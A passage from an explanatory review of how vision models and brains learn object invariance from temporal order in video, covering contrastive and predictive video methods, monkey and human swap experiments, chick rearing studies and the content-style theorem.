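Neighbouring frames usually have almost the same colours, so an encoder can match them by colour alone and learn little about shape. Methods for still images prevent this by randomly changing the colours of each copy of an image. Aubret and colleagues tested whether time could replace such changes, using two simulated environments and two real video datasets, ToyBox and CORe50. The accuracies below show how often SimCLR and its time-based versions correctly identified an object's category.

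| Positive pair | Simulated house | Simulated grey toys | ToyBox | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of one image | 32.8% | 52.7% | 31.3% | 54.4% |
| Neighbouring frames | 36.9% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Neighbouring frames with alterations | 53.7% | 62.1% | 37.8% | 61.0% |

On both sets of real video, training on neighbouring frames alone worked less well than training on ordinary image alterations, by 12.4 points on ToyBox. Combining the two worked best in every case, and the same pattern held on the real videos for BYOL and VICReg. Aubret and colleagues attribute the weakness of neighbouring frames alone to colour, because nothing in their videos taught the encoder to ignore it. They suggest that changing light and shadows might eventually teach it to.

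Some of these gains depended on information that raw video doesn't contain. In the simulated house, the virtual child carried the toy from room to room, which produced pairs of frames showing the same toy against different backgrounds. An ordinary video of a mug on a desk doesn't contain such pairs. To imitate them with CORe50, the researchers often paired frames from separate recordings of the same object, which required labels identifying the object in each recording.

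### Pairing objects instead of whole frames

Because whole frames can match on their backgrounds alone, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, compared pairs of whole frames with pairs of tracked regions. They used MoCo v2, an earlier version of MoCo, and videos from a collection made for testing object trackers. Their region tracking works as follows:

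1. A program that needs no labels outlines up to 300 regions in each frame that might be objects.
2. A network already trained on the still frames computes features for each region.
3. The program compares each region's features with those of the regions in the next frame, and combines the similarities along chains of frames by multiplying them. One bad match anywhere in a chain therefore gives it a low score.
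4. Chains that score above a threshold become tracks, and two regions from the same track form a positive pair.
5. Training averages the loss on these region pairs with the loss on whole frames.

The two frames in each pair were at least 40 frames apart. A linear probe on ImageNet reached 30.33% accuracy when the encoder had learned from altered copies of single frames and 29.34% when it had learned from pairs of whole frames, so adding time on its own did not help. Accuracy rose to 36.51% with tracked regions. It was 37.45% with tracks drawn by people, so the automatic tracker's mistakes lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

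Part of the seven-point gain could come from training on object-sized regions rather than from tracking them, since none of the four encoders learned from regions without tracking. Elsewhere in the paper, Purushwalkam and Gupta report that an encoder trained on cropped objects from still photographs recognized isolated objects better than one trained on the full photographs (75.29 against 71.94). They argue that random crops of a busy scene often contain different things, such as a chair and a table, and that treating these as a positive pair teaches the encoder to confuse them.

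Another option is to have a trained detector find the objects. In *Representation learning from videos in-the-wild*, Romijnders, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) ran one on YouTube videos and treated any two objects with the same class label as a positive pair. The method still relies on human labels, because people had labelled the detector's training images. Across 19 image-recognition tasks, average accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1%. When the researchers kept the detector's class labels but put the boxes in random places, accuracy was still 63.4%. With random labels as well, it fell to 60.3%. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the class labels rather than the positions of the boxes.

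*Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) uses a network that itself divides each frame into objects. The network describes a frame with several lists of numbers, called slots, each meant to represent one object. The same slot in two consecutive frames forms a positive pair, and all other slots are negatives, including those for other objects in the same video. This contrasts the mug's slot with the desk's, which pairs of whole frames never do, so the encoder cannot match the mug from frame to frame by representing the desk.

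Attention pooling needs neither tracks nor slots. VITO, the method presented in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations*, uses it. The encoder first computes a grid of features h_i, one list of numbers for each position in the image. Ordinary pooling averages them all. Attention pooling gives each position a score a_i and computes a weighted average:

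w_i = exp(a_i) / Σ exp(a_j)

representation = Σ w_i h_i

Suppose the mug covers 5 of 49 positions. In an ordinary average it has about 10% of the weight. If its positions score 3 and the others score 0, its share rises to 70%. The network learns to assign the scores during training, because the loss falls when the weights are higher for content that appears in both frames of a pair but not in the negatives. Both the mug and the desk under it meet this condition, so the loss alone doesn't ensure that the weight goes to the object.

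### Learning from video without slowness

Some of the best-known video methods don't require neighbouring frames to have similar representations. VideoMAE, for example, hides most of a video and trains a network to reconstruct the missing pixels. According to Kuhn and colleagues, neighbouring frames are so alike that the network could copy a hidden patch from the frame before. VideoMAE therefore uses tube masking, which hides the same positions in every frame, and can hide 90–95% of the video. This objective prevents collapse, because a constant representation would lack the information needed to reconstruct the pixels. It doesn't encourage invariance, however, because the network has to keep track of a turning mug's angle, colour and lighting to reconstruct it.

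V-JEPA also hides parts of the video for the whole length of the clip, but it predicts their representations instead of their pixels. The encoder processes the visible parts, and a predictor estimates the representation of each hidden part. The targets come from a copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow the original's, much as in BYOL, and the method relies on the same kind of asymmetry to avoid collapse. Because the loss compares each prediction with the target for the same place and time, the representation can change from frame to frame as long as the changes are predictable, which is closer to equivariance than to invariance. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact pattern of ripples on water, whereas VideoMAE has to try to reconstruct them.

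V-JEPA 2 uses the same approach with more data, larger models, longer training and higher resolution. For robot control, it freezes the encoder and trains a separate predictor that takes the robot's actions into account. V-JEPA 2.1 adds a loss on individual patches, which makes the representation of each part of the image more informative.

LeVJEPA, the method of Kuhn and colleagues, trains an encoder to produce similar embeddings for different views of a clip, but not for different moments within it. From a clip of 16 frames, it makes one full-size view and several smaller views (four by default) with random crops and altered colours. Every view covers all 16 frames. The encoder computes a single embedding for each view, and the loss is the average squared distance between the embedding of the full-size view and those of the others. If the mug turns during the clip, the turn appears in the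 full-size view and in every crop that includes the mug, so the embedding can record it.

Some slowness might still enter indirectly. LeVJEPA randomly discards 95% of the patches in each view, which leaves a small view with about 29 of its 576 patches, fewer than two per frame. Two views are then more likely to share things that last through the clip than brief events. Consistent with this, discarding 95% of the patches raised ImageNet accuracy from 33.9% to 47.6%, while motion classification accuracy fell once more than 30% were discarded. Longer training largely made up for that loss. Tube masking, which VideoMAE needs, keeps the same patch positions in every frame. It cut LeVJEPA's ImageNet accuracy from 50.7% to 39.6%, since most of the scene then stayed hidden for the whole clip.

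### How SIGReg prevents collapse

LeVJEPA has no negatives, no predictor and no second encoder, so its agreement loss alone would allow collapse. A second term, SIGReg, rules this out by penalizing any batch of embeddings that is not spread out like a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, in every direction. The full loss is

loss = agreement loss + λ · SIGReg

with λ fixed at 0.02.

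Checking the shape of a cloud of points in 256 dimensions directly would be very hard, so SIGReg draws 1,024 random directions at each training step and projects the embeddings onto each one. This gives one number x per clip and direction. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies this by showing that the cloud is a standard Gaussian exactly when its projection onto every direction is a standard Gaussian.

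For each direction, SIGReg compares the numbers with the bell curve through their characteristic function φ(t), the average of e^(itx) over the batch. This function determines a distribution completely, and for the bell curve it equals e^(−t²/2). The penalty for one direction is

∫ | φ(t) − e^(−t²/2) |² e^(−t²/2) dt

and SIGReg averages it over all the directions.

If the encoder collapses, x is the same for every clip, and φ(t) has size 1 at every t. The bell curve's function falls towards 0 as t grows, so the two can't match, and the integral is at least 0.41 whichever constant the encoder produces. For a batch of 3,072 embeddings that follow the bell curve, the integral averages about 0.0003. SIGReg also penalizes partial collapse, in which the embeddings vary in some directions but not others. It controls the entire shape of the distribution, whereas VICReg controls only variances and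 correlations.

A collapsed encoder can never minimise this term, but if λ were too small, it could still have a low total loss. SIGReg also doesn't determine what the embeddings represent. They could form a perfect Gaussian distribution while separating clips by kitchen and ignoring the mugs.

Kuhn and colleagues compared the three approaches using the same videos and the same total computation. On ImageNet, LeVJEPA reached 61.0%, VideoMAEv2 (a later version of VideoMAE) 53.4% and V-JEPA 2 51.6%. On Something-Something-v2, which tests how well models classify movements, VideoMAEv2 led with 43.6%, followed by V-JEPA 2 at 42.5% and LeVJEPA at 40.4%. These results are consistent with the idea that rewarding agreement helps a model name objects but loses some information about change, although the methods differ in too many other ways to prove it. The training set was also small, a fifth of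 a standard collection of action videos, and V-JEPA 2 was designed for far larger ones.

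## Do animals learn to recognise objects this way?

Simulated neurons can learn invariance from the order of images. To test whether brains do too, researchers have altered the order in which animals and people see things. If a brain treats images that appear close together in time as views of one object, someone who repeatedly sees one object turn into another should begin to confuse the two.

### Swapping objects in front of monkeys

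*Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex* (Li and DiCarlo, 2008) tested this prediction in macaques, with recordings from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that monkeys and people use to recognize objects. A typical neuron there responds more to some objects than to others and mostly keeps the same ranking when the objects move or change size. Neuroscientists call this tolerance. It is looser than strict invariance because the strength of the response can change as long as the ranking stays the same.

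The monkey looked freely at a blank screen until an object appeared above or below the point where it was looking, then moved its eyes to the object. At one of the two positions, the computer swapped the object for a different one during the eye movement, so a boat that appeared above the monkey's gaze might be a football by the time the monkey looked straight at it. Objects at the other position did not change. After many swaps, neurons that had favoured the boat favoured it less at the swapped position, or even came to favour the football, while their preference at the other position stayed the same.

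That result might have applied only to eye movements and changes of position. So in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, Li and DiCarlo (2010) ran a version in which the object changed size while the monkey kept looking straight at it. For each recording site, which usually picks up several neurons, they chose a preferred object and a less preferred one from a set of 96. They measured the responses to both at three sizes, before and after the altered experience.

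During the exposure phase, an object stayed on the screen for 100 milliseconds after the monkey looked at it and then changed size. Half of the changes also replaced the object with a different one, so that a medium-sized boat became a large football. For a given site, the swaps always involved the same size. If that was the largest size, changes to and from the smallest size kept the object's identity, and the monkey saw them equally often. These changes served as a control, because neurons can also change their responses to an image just from seeing it many times.

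Each site received 800 to 1,600 swaps in two to three hours. Across 27 sites, at the swapped size, the difference between the responses to the two objects fell by 9.2 spikes per second for every 800 swaps. It didn't change significantly at the control size. The average site had started with a difference of about 20 spikes per second, so one session removed roughly half of that difference. Responses to a second pair of objects, which the monkey saw only in the tests, didn't change.

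Objects in the real world don't jump from one size to another, so Li and DiCarlo also used smooth 200-millisecond animations in which one shape grew or shrank while turning into the other. At 15 new sites, the preference fell by 10.3 spikes per second at the swapped size and rose by 2.8 at the control size. The learning therefore doesn't depend on abrupt changes.

In a third experiment, the size changes went in only one direction. The response to the later image in each pair changed more than the response to the earlier one. This fits the trace rule, in which activity left over from one view strengthens the connections from the next.

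Bart and Hegdé point out that everyday vision also produces false links, because quick movements and sudden occlusions often put different objects in view one after the other. Those links are mostly random, so they do little harm across many neurons, whereas the swap experiments repeated the same false link hundreds of times.

### Can the same experience build tolerance?

Breaking an adult monkey's tolerance is only indirect evidence that the monkey originally acquired it from temporal order. Li and DiCarlo looked for more direct evidence in sites that preferred the boat at medium size but had little preference at the control size, so their tolerance could still increase. At the control size, the monkeys saw normal sequences, in which the object stayed the same when its size changed. The sites' preference for the boat spread to the control size.

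The researchers sorted the sites using separate data from those used to measure the change. Otherwise, sites whose first measurement was low by chance would have seemed to improve on the second. But the significant gains came from groups of only 9 and 15 sites, after the researchers pooled the size experiments with the earlier position experiment. This evidence is much thinner than the evidence for breaking.

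The monkeys were also adults with years of visual experience. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025) describes the experimental evidence for unsupervised learning in the brain as limited to a few indirect observations, including the changes in inferior temporal cortex. That is a fair description of the evidence on how brains develop, but the swap experiments directly show that temporal order changes what adult neurons respond to.

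### From neurons to human recognition

A large change in individual neurons doesn't necessarily produce a large change in what an animal can recognize. The monkeys' neurons lost about 25% of their preference per hour, but an earlier experiment with a similar swap changed people's performance by only about 3%. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, investigated whether the two findings were compatible.

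The researchers first ran the size experiment on 174 people recruited online. Each person saw pairs of faces, one medium and one large, shown in quick succession for 100 milliseconds each. Between rounds of 400 pairs, the researchers tested how well the person could tell two faces apart.

- When the pairs swapped one face for another (102 people), the large versions of those faces became harder to tell apart.
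- When both images in a pair showed the same face (36 people), the large versions became easier to tell apart.
- When 37 people saw normal pairs first and swapped pairs afterwards, their performance improved and then got worse again.

The improvement with normal pairs shows that experience can build tolerance in behaviour, which the monkey study had shown only in a few neurons. In both directions, the effect levelled off after about 800 pairs.

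Jia and colleagues then tried to predict these changes from the monkey data, using a model with three parts:

1. A simulated population of neurons, with response statistics taken from 168 recording sites in monkeys.
2. A learning rule that updates each neuron after every pair of images: change in response to the first image = α × (response to the second − response to the first).
3. A fixed weighted sum of the neurons' responses that decides between two objects, much like a linear probe.

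The rule can both build and break tolerance. Suppose a neuron responds with a strength of 10 to a medium boat, 2 to a medium football, and 5 to large versions of both. Normal experience pairs the two boats and the two footballs, so the response to the large boat rises towards 10 and the response to the large football falls towards 2. The neuron now prefers boats at both sizes. Swapped experience pairs the large boat with the medium football and the large football with the medium boat, so the neuron comes to prefer the large football to the large boat.

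The researchers set α using the monkey recordings and the weighted sum using people's performance before the exposure. Without being fitted to the human learning, the model largely predicted the average direction, size and time course of the changes. This is good evidence that large changes in neurons are compatible with small changes in behaviour.

However, the rule describes the neurons' responses without explaining how connections in the brain change. It adjusts the response to the first image of a pair, whereas Li and DiCarlo found more change for the second. This difference matters little for the experiment used to set α, because both orders were equally common. The comparison between monkeys and people also involves different tasks. The monkeys saw objects so different from one another that people tell them apart almost perfectly, so a test with those objects could not have shown any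 learning in people. Jia and colleagues used faces because they were hard enough to tell apart to leave room for change.

### How much of human robustness could this explain?

In the human experiment, the exposure images had no background, but the test images showed faces of varying position, size and pose on random backgrounds. The improvement therefore carried over to new backgrounds, which is encouraging for robustness to context shift. It didn't carry over to other faces, or to the same faces at a size not shown during exposure. If all learning were this specific, people would need to see every object in every condition and could never recognize an unfamiliar bus lying on its side.

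Li and DiCarlo argue that learning at earlier stages of the visual system could solve this problem. A cell that learned to respond to an edge in any position would contribute to tolerance for every object with such an edge. They also found that learning spread to a size that the monkeys had seen only in tests. The preference changed at 3 degrees of visual angle in the experiment with one-way changes between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. But 3 degrees lies between the two exposed sizes, and there was still no change for the control objects, so this is far from general robustness.

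Animals can also learn to tolerate changes in viewpoint without temporal order. *Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance* (Van Meel and Op de Beeck, 2018) reviews experiments in which monkeys learned to tell similar objects apart at each of four viewing angles separately, without ever seeing an object rotate. Afterwards, they could recognize the objects across changes of up to 60 degrees, while monkeys without this practice could not. This training took weeks and rewarded correct answers, whereas the swap experiments changed neurons within hours and didn't depend on reward. Learning from temporal order is probably closer to what happens in everyday vision.

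### Rotating faces

Changes of viewpoint are harder for a vision system than changes of size, because they bring new parts of the object into view. Van Meel and Op de Beeck tested viewpoint changes by showing people computer-generated heads that turned from a front view to 60 degrees to the side, in steps of 10 degrees. Half of the heads kept the same face throughout the turn, as real heads do, while the others gradually changed into a different face. This let the researchers test whether experience can build tolerance to changes of viewpoint as well as break it.

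Before and after 17.5 minutes of this training, twenty people judged whether a front view and a side view showed the same person. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Correct answer | The two views had appeared in one rotation | They had not |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | +9.5 | +6.8 |
| Different people | −3.1 | +7.9 |

People generally improved with practice, but not at telling apart two faces that had turned into each other, and this 11-point difference is statistically significant. Seeing a face rotate normally gave an advantage of only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. The behavioural experiment therefore found that false sequences disrupt tolerance, but did not show that tolerance is learned from true ones.

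A second experiment scanned the brains of 20 other people and found the opposite pattern. It relied on adaptation, the tendency of brain activity to fall when the same thing appears twice. For untrained faces, two face-selective areas showed adaptation when the same view was repeated but not when the view changed. After training with normal rotations, both areas showed some adaptation across views, which suggests they had begun to respond to the two views as the same person. Training with morphed rotations had no detectable effect.

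The scanning result is weak. Van Meel and Op de Beeck say it wouldn't be significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran, and a direct comparison of the two kinds of training showed no significant difference in their effects in any brain area. They suggest that training had more room to reduce people's tolerance than to increase it, because their accuracy was already 73.1% beforehand, while the brain areas had no measurable tolerance to lose. That would explain the mismatch, but noise in two small experiments would explain it too.

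The training was also brief. Each head turned back and forth only 24 times, whereas people saw 1,600 pairs of images in the study by Jia and colleagues. Failing to detect a benefit after so little experience doesn't show that normal rotation has none. Still, for changes of viewpoint, these two experiments give stronger evidence that experience can break invariance than that it can build it.

### Chicks raised with a single object

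Adults have already learned to see, so experiments on them can't show how the ability first develops. Newly hatched chicks allow a stricter test, because researchers can control everything the chicks see. Chicks also imprint on an object they see early in life and stay close to it, so the time a chick spends near a picture indicates whether it recognises that object in the picture.

Justin Wood's laboratory has automated this method. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024), each chick lived in a chamber with no real objects and saw a single virtual object on screens. Computers presented the images and recorded behaviour around the clock for up to two weeks. Chicks could recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, even though the drawings moved through the same range of viewpoints. Continuous motion was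 therefore not enough for recognition without suitable images.

The laboratory also has evidence that smooth motion helps. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (2015), chicks saw an object from only three views spanning 30 degrees, and the view changed abruptly once a second. They recognized the object less well than chicks in an earlier study, who had seen the same objects turn smoothly through 60 degrees at 24 images a second.

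The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the two groups differed in more than smoothness. One group saw more images, covering twice the range of viewpoints, so it might have done better even with the images in scrambled order. According to the paper, further studies would have to separate these factors.

A related claim from the same laboratory has failed a replication. Wood had reported that chicks with equal experience of slowly and quickly rotating objects preferred the slow ones, which seemed to show that slow motion mattered for learning to recognize objects. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* (Lemaire, 2020) found no preference with a simple blue cube and a strong preference for fast rotation with objects like those in the original study. The chicks also preferred fast rotation when the frame rate was lowered from 120 to 24 images a second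 to test whether their fast vision explained the discrepancy. This result is only indirect evidence about learning, because a chick can recognize an object and still prefer to watch a different one.

Researchers can also give a chick and a neural network nearly the same visual experience. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) raised chicks with one object and rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video game engine. They recorded what a virtual agent saw as it moved around, then used those images to train networks, including the two main types used for vision, convolutional networks and transformers. They propose that a visual system develops by gradually fitting itself to the patterns it encounters in space and time.

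This is a fairer comparison than most, because networks usually train on millions of photographs that no newborn animal has seen. But an agent that moves differently from a chick will produce different images, and similar performance doesn't prove that the chick and the network learned in the same way. Tests in a chamber with one object also can't show whether either would recognise objects in clutter, in fog or against an unfamiliar background.

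### A learning rule that reproduces the swap

If brains do learn from temporal order, they need some protection against collapse. Many artificial methods use negatives, but a brain would then have to switch quickly between strengthening and weakening connections, depending on whether two successive images were related. Nobody knows whether brains can do that. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, propose a rule that needs no negatives:

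change in weight j = η x_j f′(a) [ −dz/dt + (λ/σ²)(z − z̄) ]

Here x_j is the activity of input j and z is the neuron's output. f′(a) measures how sensitive the output is to the total input a, and η sets the speed of learning. The terms in the square brackets determine whether the active connections become stronger or weaker.

The first term, −dz/dt, opposes change. If the output drops as a mug turns, dz/dt is negative, so the connections from the new view grow stronger and the output will drop less next time. On its own, this term silences the neuron, because a silent neuron's output never changes.

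The second term is Hebbian and prevents this by pushing the output away from its running average, z̄. Dividing by the recent variance, σ², makes the push stronger the less the output varies, which prevents both collapse and runaway activity. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. In networks with several neurons per layer, Halvagal and Zenke add a third term that stops the neurons from all learning the same thing, so the complete rule closely resembles VICReg.

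They simulated the 2008 swap experiment by first training a deep network on natural images until its output neurons responded to objects regardless of position. They then showed it objects at three positions on a grey canvas while the rule continued to adjust the network. Whenever an object moved from one particular outer position to the centre, they swapped it for another. The neurons gradually lost their preference for one object over the other at the swapped position but kept it at the other outer position, and their responses to control objects didn't change. As in the monkeys, the loss came from both a weaker response to the preferred object and a stronger response to the other one.

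The match is only qualitative, since the simulated responses have arbitrary units and can't be compared with spikes per second. Individual neurons in the trace-rule model that Bart and Hegdé discuss also learned false links, and almost any rule that makes successive responses more alike would probably reproduce the basic swap result. The match therefore supports the general idea more than any particular equation.

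The simulation shows that a single rule can both reproduce the swap and learn useful representations from scratch. On STL-10, a collection of small photographs, a linear probe reached 63.2% accuracy when each layer of the network learned separately, as a brain might, compared with 31.6% for a probe on the raw pixels. Without the term that opposes change, accuracy fell to 27.0%, and shuffling the images to break up related ones had a similar effect. Training the whole network together, with a method that brains may not be able to use, raised accuracy to 72.5%.

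These figures come from pairs of altered photographs used in place of neighbouring video frames. Halvagal and Zenke also trained networks on computer-generated videos of simple shapes, where the rule again separated objects by identity, but not without the term that opposes change. Neither experiment measured a robustness gap, so a separate test is needed to show whether a rule that reproduces how monkeys' neurons learn also accounts for the robustness of monkeys' vision.

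## Which changes do video-trained models learn to ignore?

In Li and DiCarlo's experiments, neurons linked a boat to a football only because the two images kept appearing together. A network trained on neighbouring frames should likewise keep anything the frames share and drop anything that differs between them. In the example of the mug turning on a desk, it would drop the mug's angle but keep both the mug and the desk.

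Training on video should therefore make a representation more invariant to viewpoint. It should do little to make it invariant to background, and may reduce that invariance, unless the background often changes between paired frames while the object stays in view.

### The content and style theorem

A theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, makes this reasoning exact. They assume that hidden causes produce each image through an unknown function f. They call the causes that stay the same within a positive pair content, c, and those that may change style, s:

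x = f(c, s)

x′ = f(c, s′)

The encoder g turns an image into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each content variable. Training minimises

average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term measures the disagreement within pairs. H is the entropy of the representations, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available range, so subtracting it discourages collapse. The theorem is that any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum represents all of the content and none of the style, meaning g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h.

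The proof has three steps:

1. An encoder that ignores style and spreads the content evenly has no disagreement and the highest possible entropy. Any other encoder that reaches the minimum must match it on both.
2. Suppose such an encoder still depended on a style variable. The theorem assumes that every style variable has some chance of changing within a pair, so some pairs would disagree, which contradicts step 1.
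3. The encoder therefore depends only on content. A smooth function that spreads the content evenly over the whole range must also be invertible, so no content is lost.

Unlike the theorem about slow feature analysis, this one doesn't require the causes to be independent, but it recovers the content only as a block, in which the mug and the desk may be thoroughly mixed. It also assumes that two different scenes never produce the same image. InfoNCE approximates the same loss with very many negatives, because pushing negatives apart spreads the representations out.

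Von Kügelgen and colleagues were considering altered copies of photographs, but the mathematics doesn't depend on where the pairs come from. For video, "content" means whatever stays the same between paired frames, whether or not it matters for the task. For example, the desk counts as content if every pair shows the mug on the same desk.

The theorem's conclusion also doesn't depend on how often something changes. If the background changed in just 1% of pairs, a perfect encoder would have to ignore it entirely. The same would be true of the object if it changed in 1% of pairs because the person had looked at something else. Real video contains both kinds of pair, so training has to compromise in a way the theorem doesn't describe.

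The researchers also tested the idea on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot, a hare and a dragon, whose hidden causes they all knew. They trained networks with InfoNCE on different kinds of pairs, then tried to recover the causes from the representations. The table gives accuracy for the object's class and R² for the background colour.

| Difference between the two pictures in a pair | Object class | Background colour |
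|---|---|---|
| Object's rotation | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Object's rotation and all colours in the scene | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small random crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Small random crops with altered colours | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The pairs that differ only in rotation are the closest to a video of a turning mug, and the encoder trained on them encoded both the object and the background. When the colours changed as well, the encoder no longer encoded the background colour, but it encoded the object no worse than before.

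With small crops, accuracy was 0.14, no better than guessing among seven classes. The encoder had therefore matched the crops by background colour and learned nothing usable about the object. Some small crops probably missed the object, which would partly explain this. Still, the result suggests that a real network may learn one easy shared feature instead of representing everything that a pair has in common.

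In a separate simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues could recover almost none of the style (R² of 0.07) when it was independent of the content. When they made style depend on content, R² rose to 0.80, presumably because content then predicts style. If mugs are usually in kitchens, a perfect representation of the mug is enough to guess the kitchen.

### Backgrounds that never change

Sobal and colleagues (2022) constructed a worst case in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They made 17-frame videos of a dot moving over a noisy background and trained networks to predict the representation of the next frame from the current one and the dot's movement. They then used a linear probe to test whether the dot's position could be recovered from the representations. It could when the noise changed in every frame, but not when each video had its own fixed noise pattern,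 even when the networks were trained on a million videos and tuned separately for each level of noise. With a network trained to reconstruct pixels, the position could be recovered despite the fixed noise unless the noise was very bright.

An encoder can reduce the prediction error to zero by copying the noise and ignoring the dot, because successive frames then have identical representations. Different videos have different noise patterns, so the outputs vary enough to satisfy VICReg's variance penalty. The noise is independent across pixels, so the correlation penalty is also zero. These protections against collapse don't help because the representation hasn't collapsed; it contains a lot of information, but about the noise instead of the dot.

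Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is artificial. They suspect that a model trained on dash-cam video could have the same problem and might represent the slow, predictable clouds instead of the traffic.

*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) traces the failure in contrastive methods to the choice of negatives. In the earlier InfoNCE example, with three negatives and a temperature of 0.2, suppose the encoder represents only the desk.

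- If the negatives come from other videos, with other desks, the neighbouring frame might have a similarity of 1 and the negatives 0. The loss is then 0.02, which is almost perfect.
- If the negatives come from other moments in the same video, they show the same desk and also have a similarity of 1. The loss is 1.39, as bad as for a collapsed encoder.

Gulati and Nemenman tested both choices on the moving dot and on real footage of a swinging pendulum, to which they added noise. With fixed noise and negatives from other videos, the error rose towards chance level as the noise increased. When they plotted the pendulum representation, it formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle without noise, but broke into clusters, each belonging to one video, with fixed noise. Negatives from the same video restored the ring and brought the error close to that of a network trained on the correct answers.

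They also let the dot's noisy background drift at different speeds. With negatives from other videos, errors always grew as the drift slowed. With negatives from the same video, errors peaked when the background took about as long to change as the video lasted, because the background differed between distant frames but still matched between neighbouring ones. Making the videos longer lowered this peak but did not help the standard method.

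For object recognition, however, this remedy has a serious drawback. A mug remains the same mug throughout a video, so negatives from that video remove the incentive to represent either the mug or the desk. Gulati and Nemenman want to recover motion, so anything constant is a nuisance to them, but a classifier needs to represent the mug and not the desk. Timing can separate the two only if someone picks up the mug or carries it elsewhere. Otherwise the method needs another way to separate them, such as tracked regions or crops.

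Methods that predict future representations, such as V-JEPA, may learn features for reasons other than slowness. Levy (2026) points out in *Predictive Closure* that features can help predict one another. It's hard to predict when a traffic light will change, but its colour helps predict whether the cars will stop. A model can therefore reduce its total error by representing the light. Levy's controlled experiments confirm that models can represent unpredictable features better when those features help predict others. If this holds for street video, a predictive model may retain more of the fast-changing scene than the moving-dot experiments suggest.

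### A score for invariance

A linear probe's accuracy doesn't reveal which changes an encoder ignores, so Purushwalkam and Gupta measured this separately. Their score treats each number in the representation as a unit that either fires or doesn't:

1. Set each unit's threshold so that it fires on as large a share of all the images as one class makes up. With 100 equally common objects, that is 1%.
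2. For each object, collect images in which only one thing varies, such as the viewpoint, and find the fraction on which the unit fires.
3. Divide this fraction by the unit's overall firing rate.
4. Average the result over the ten best units for each object, then over all objects, and express it as a percentage of the highest possible value.

Suppose a unit fires on 36 of the 40 views of one mug. Its firing rate for the mug is 0.9, and dividing that by 0.01 gives 90. The highest possible value is 100, so the unit scores 90%.

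A unit that responded equally to everything could not score well, because the threshold allows it to fire on only 1% of the images. The score therefore rewards telling objects apart as well as ignoring changes. But it uses only the best units, so it could be high even if most of the representation varied with viewpoint.

The researchers measured invariance to viewpoint and lighting using photographs of 1,000 objects on a turntable. They started with encoders trained on still photographs from ImageNet. MoCo v2, which learns from cropped and otherwise altered copies of photographs, scored higher than a supervised network on occlusion (84.19 against 80.89) but lower on viewpoint (85.15 against 89.54). This makes sense, because cropping a photograph hides parts of an object but can't show it from another angle.

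They then scored their three video-trained encoders, one of which had learned from single frames, one from pairs of whole frames and one from tracked regions. The table gives the scores for the ten best units, with ImageNet accuracy for comparison.

| Measure | Single frames | Whole-frame pairs | Tracked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 81.55 | 83.87 | 84.97 |
| Direction of lighting | 82.19 | 84.47 | 88.30 |
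| Occlusion | 81.73 | 79.92 | 83.26 |
| Different objects of one category | 43.76 | 42.98 | 48.81 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 30.33 | 29.34 | 36.51 |

Pairing whole frames increased invariance to viewpoint and lighting direction, as expected, but ImageNet accuracy fell by a percentage point, so greater invariance to viewpoint is evidently not enough to improve recognition. Purushwalkam and Gupta attribute the drop to whole-frame pairs producing features of the scene rather than of the objects in it.

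Their other results complicate this explanation a little. On Pascal, an older collection of photographs, whole-frame pairs raised average precision from 61.8 to 63.89, possibly because the backgrounds in Pascal are good clues to the objects. But whole-frame pairs also raised the score, from 70.91 to 72.17, on photographs cropped to single objects, which lack most of those clues. The researchers don't report variation between training runs, so changes of one or two points may not mean much. The gains from tracked regions are larger and appear on every measure in the table.

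The scores support the prediction about viewpoint, but they can't test the one about backgrounds because none of them was measured by varying the background while keeping the object the same.

### Separating the crop from the timing

The head-camera study by Schaumlöffel and colleagues includes a test with new backgrounds. They trained models on Ego4D, then used linear probes to recognize individual objects. For COIL-100, the probe was trained on one photograph of each of 100 objects and tested on 7,100 other photographs of them. For CORe50, it was trained on videos with seven backgrounds and tested on the same objects against five new ones.

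With a ResNet-50, the full method, which pairs crops around the estimated point of gaze, did much better than ordinary training on whole frames. Accuracy rose from 64.53% to 80.12% on COIL-100 and from 22.82% to 28.26% on CORe50. With a ViT, accuracy also improved on COIL-100 but fell slightly on CORe50, from 24.02% to 23.77%.

These comparisons change the crop and the timing at once. The paper's appendix contains the results needed to separate them. In the table, "same frame" means that both images of a positive pair are altered copies of one frame, and "3 seconds" is the temporal window. (The ViT's 23.77% came from a window of 1 second.)

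| Training images | Positive pairs | COIL-100, ResNet-50 | COIL-100, ViT | CORe50, ResNet-50 | CORe50, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | Same frame | 64.53 | 79.24 | 22.82 | 24.02 |
| Whole frames | 3 seconds | 75.56 | 84.76 | 25.92 | 18.77 |
| Gaze crops | Same frame | 69.67 | 78.83 | 16.98 | 22.95 |
| Gaze crops | 3 seconds | 80.12 | 87.46 | 28.26 | 24.48 |

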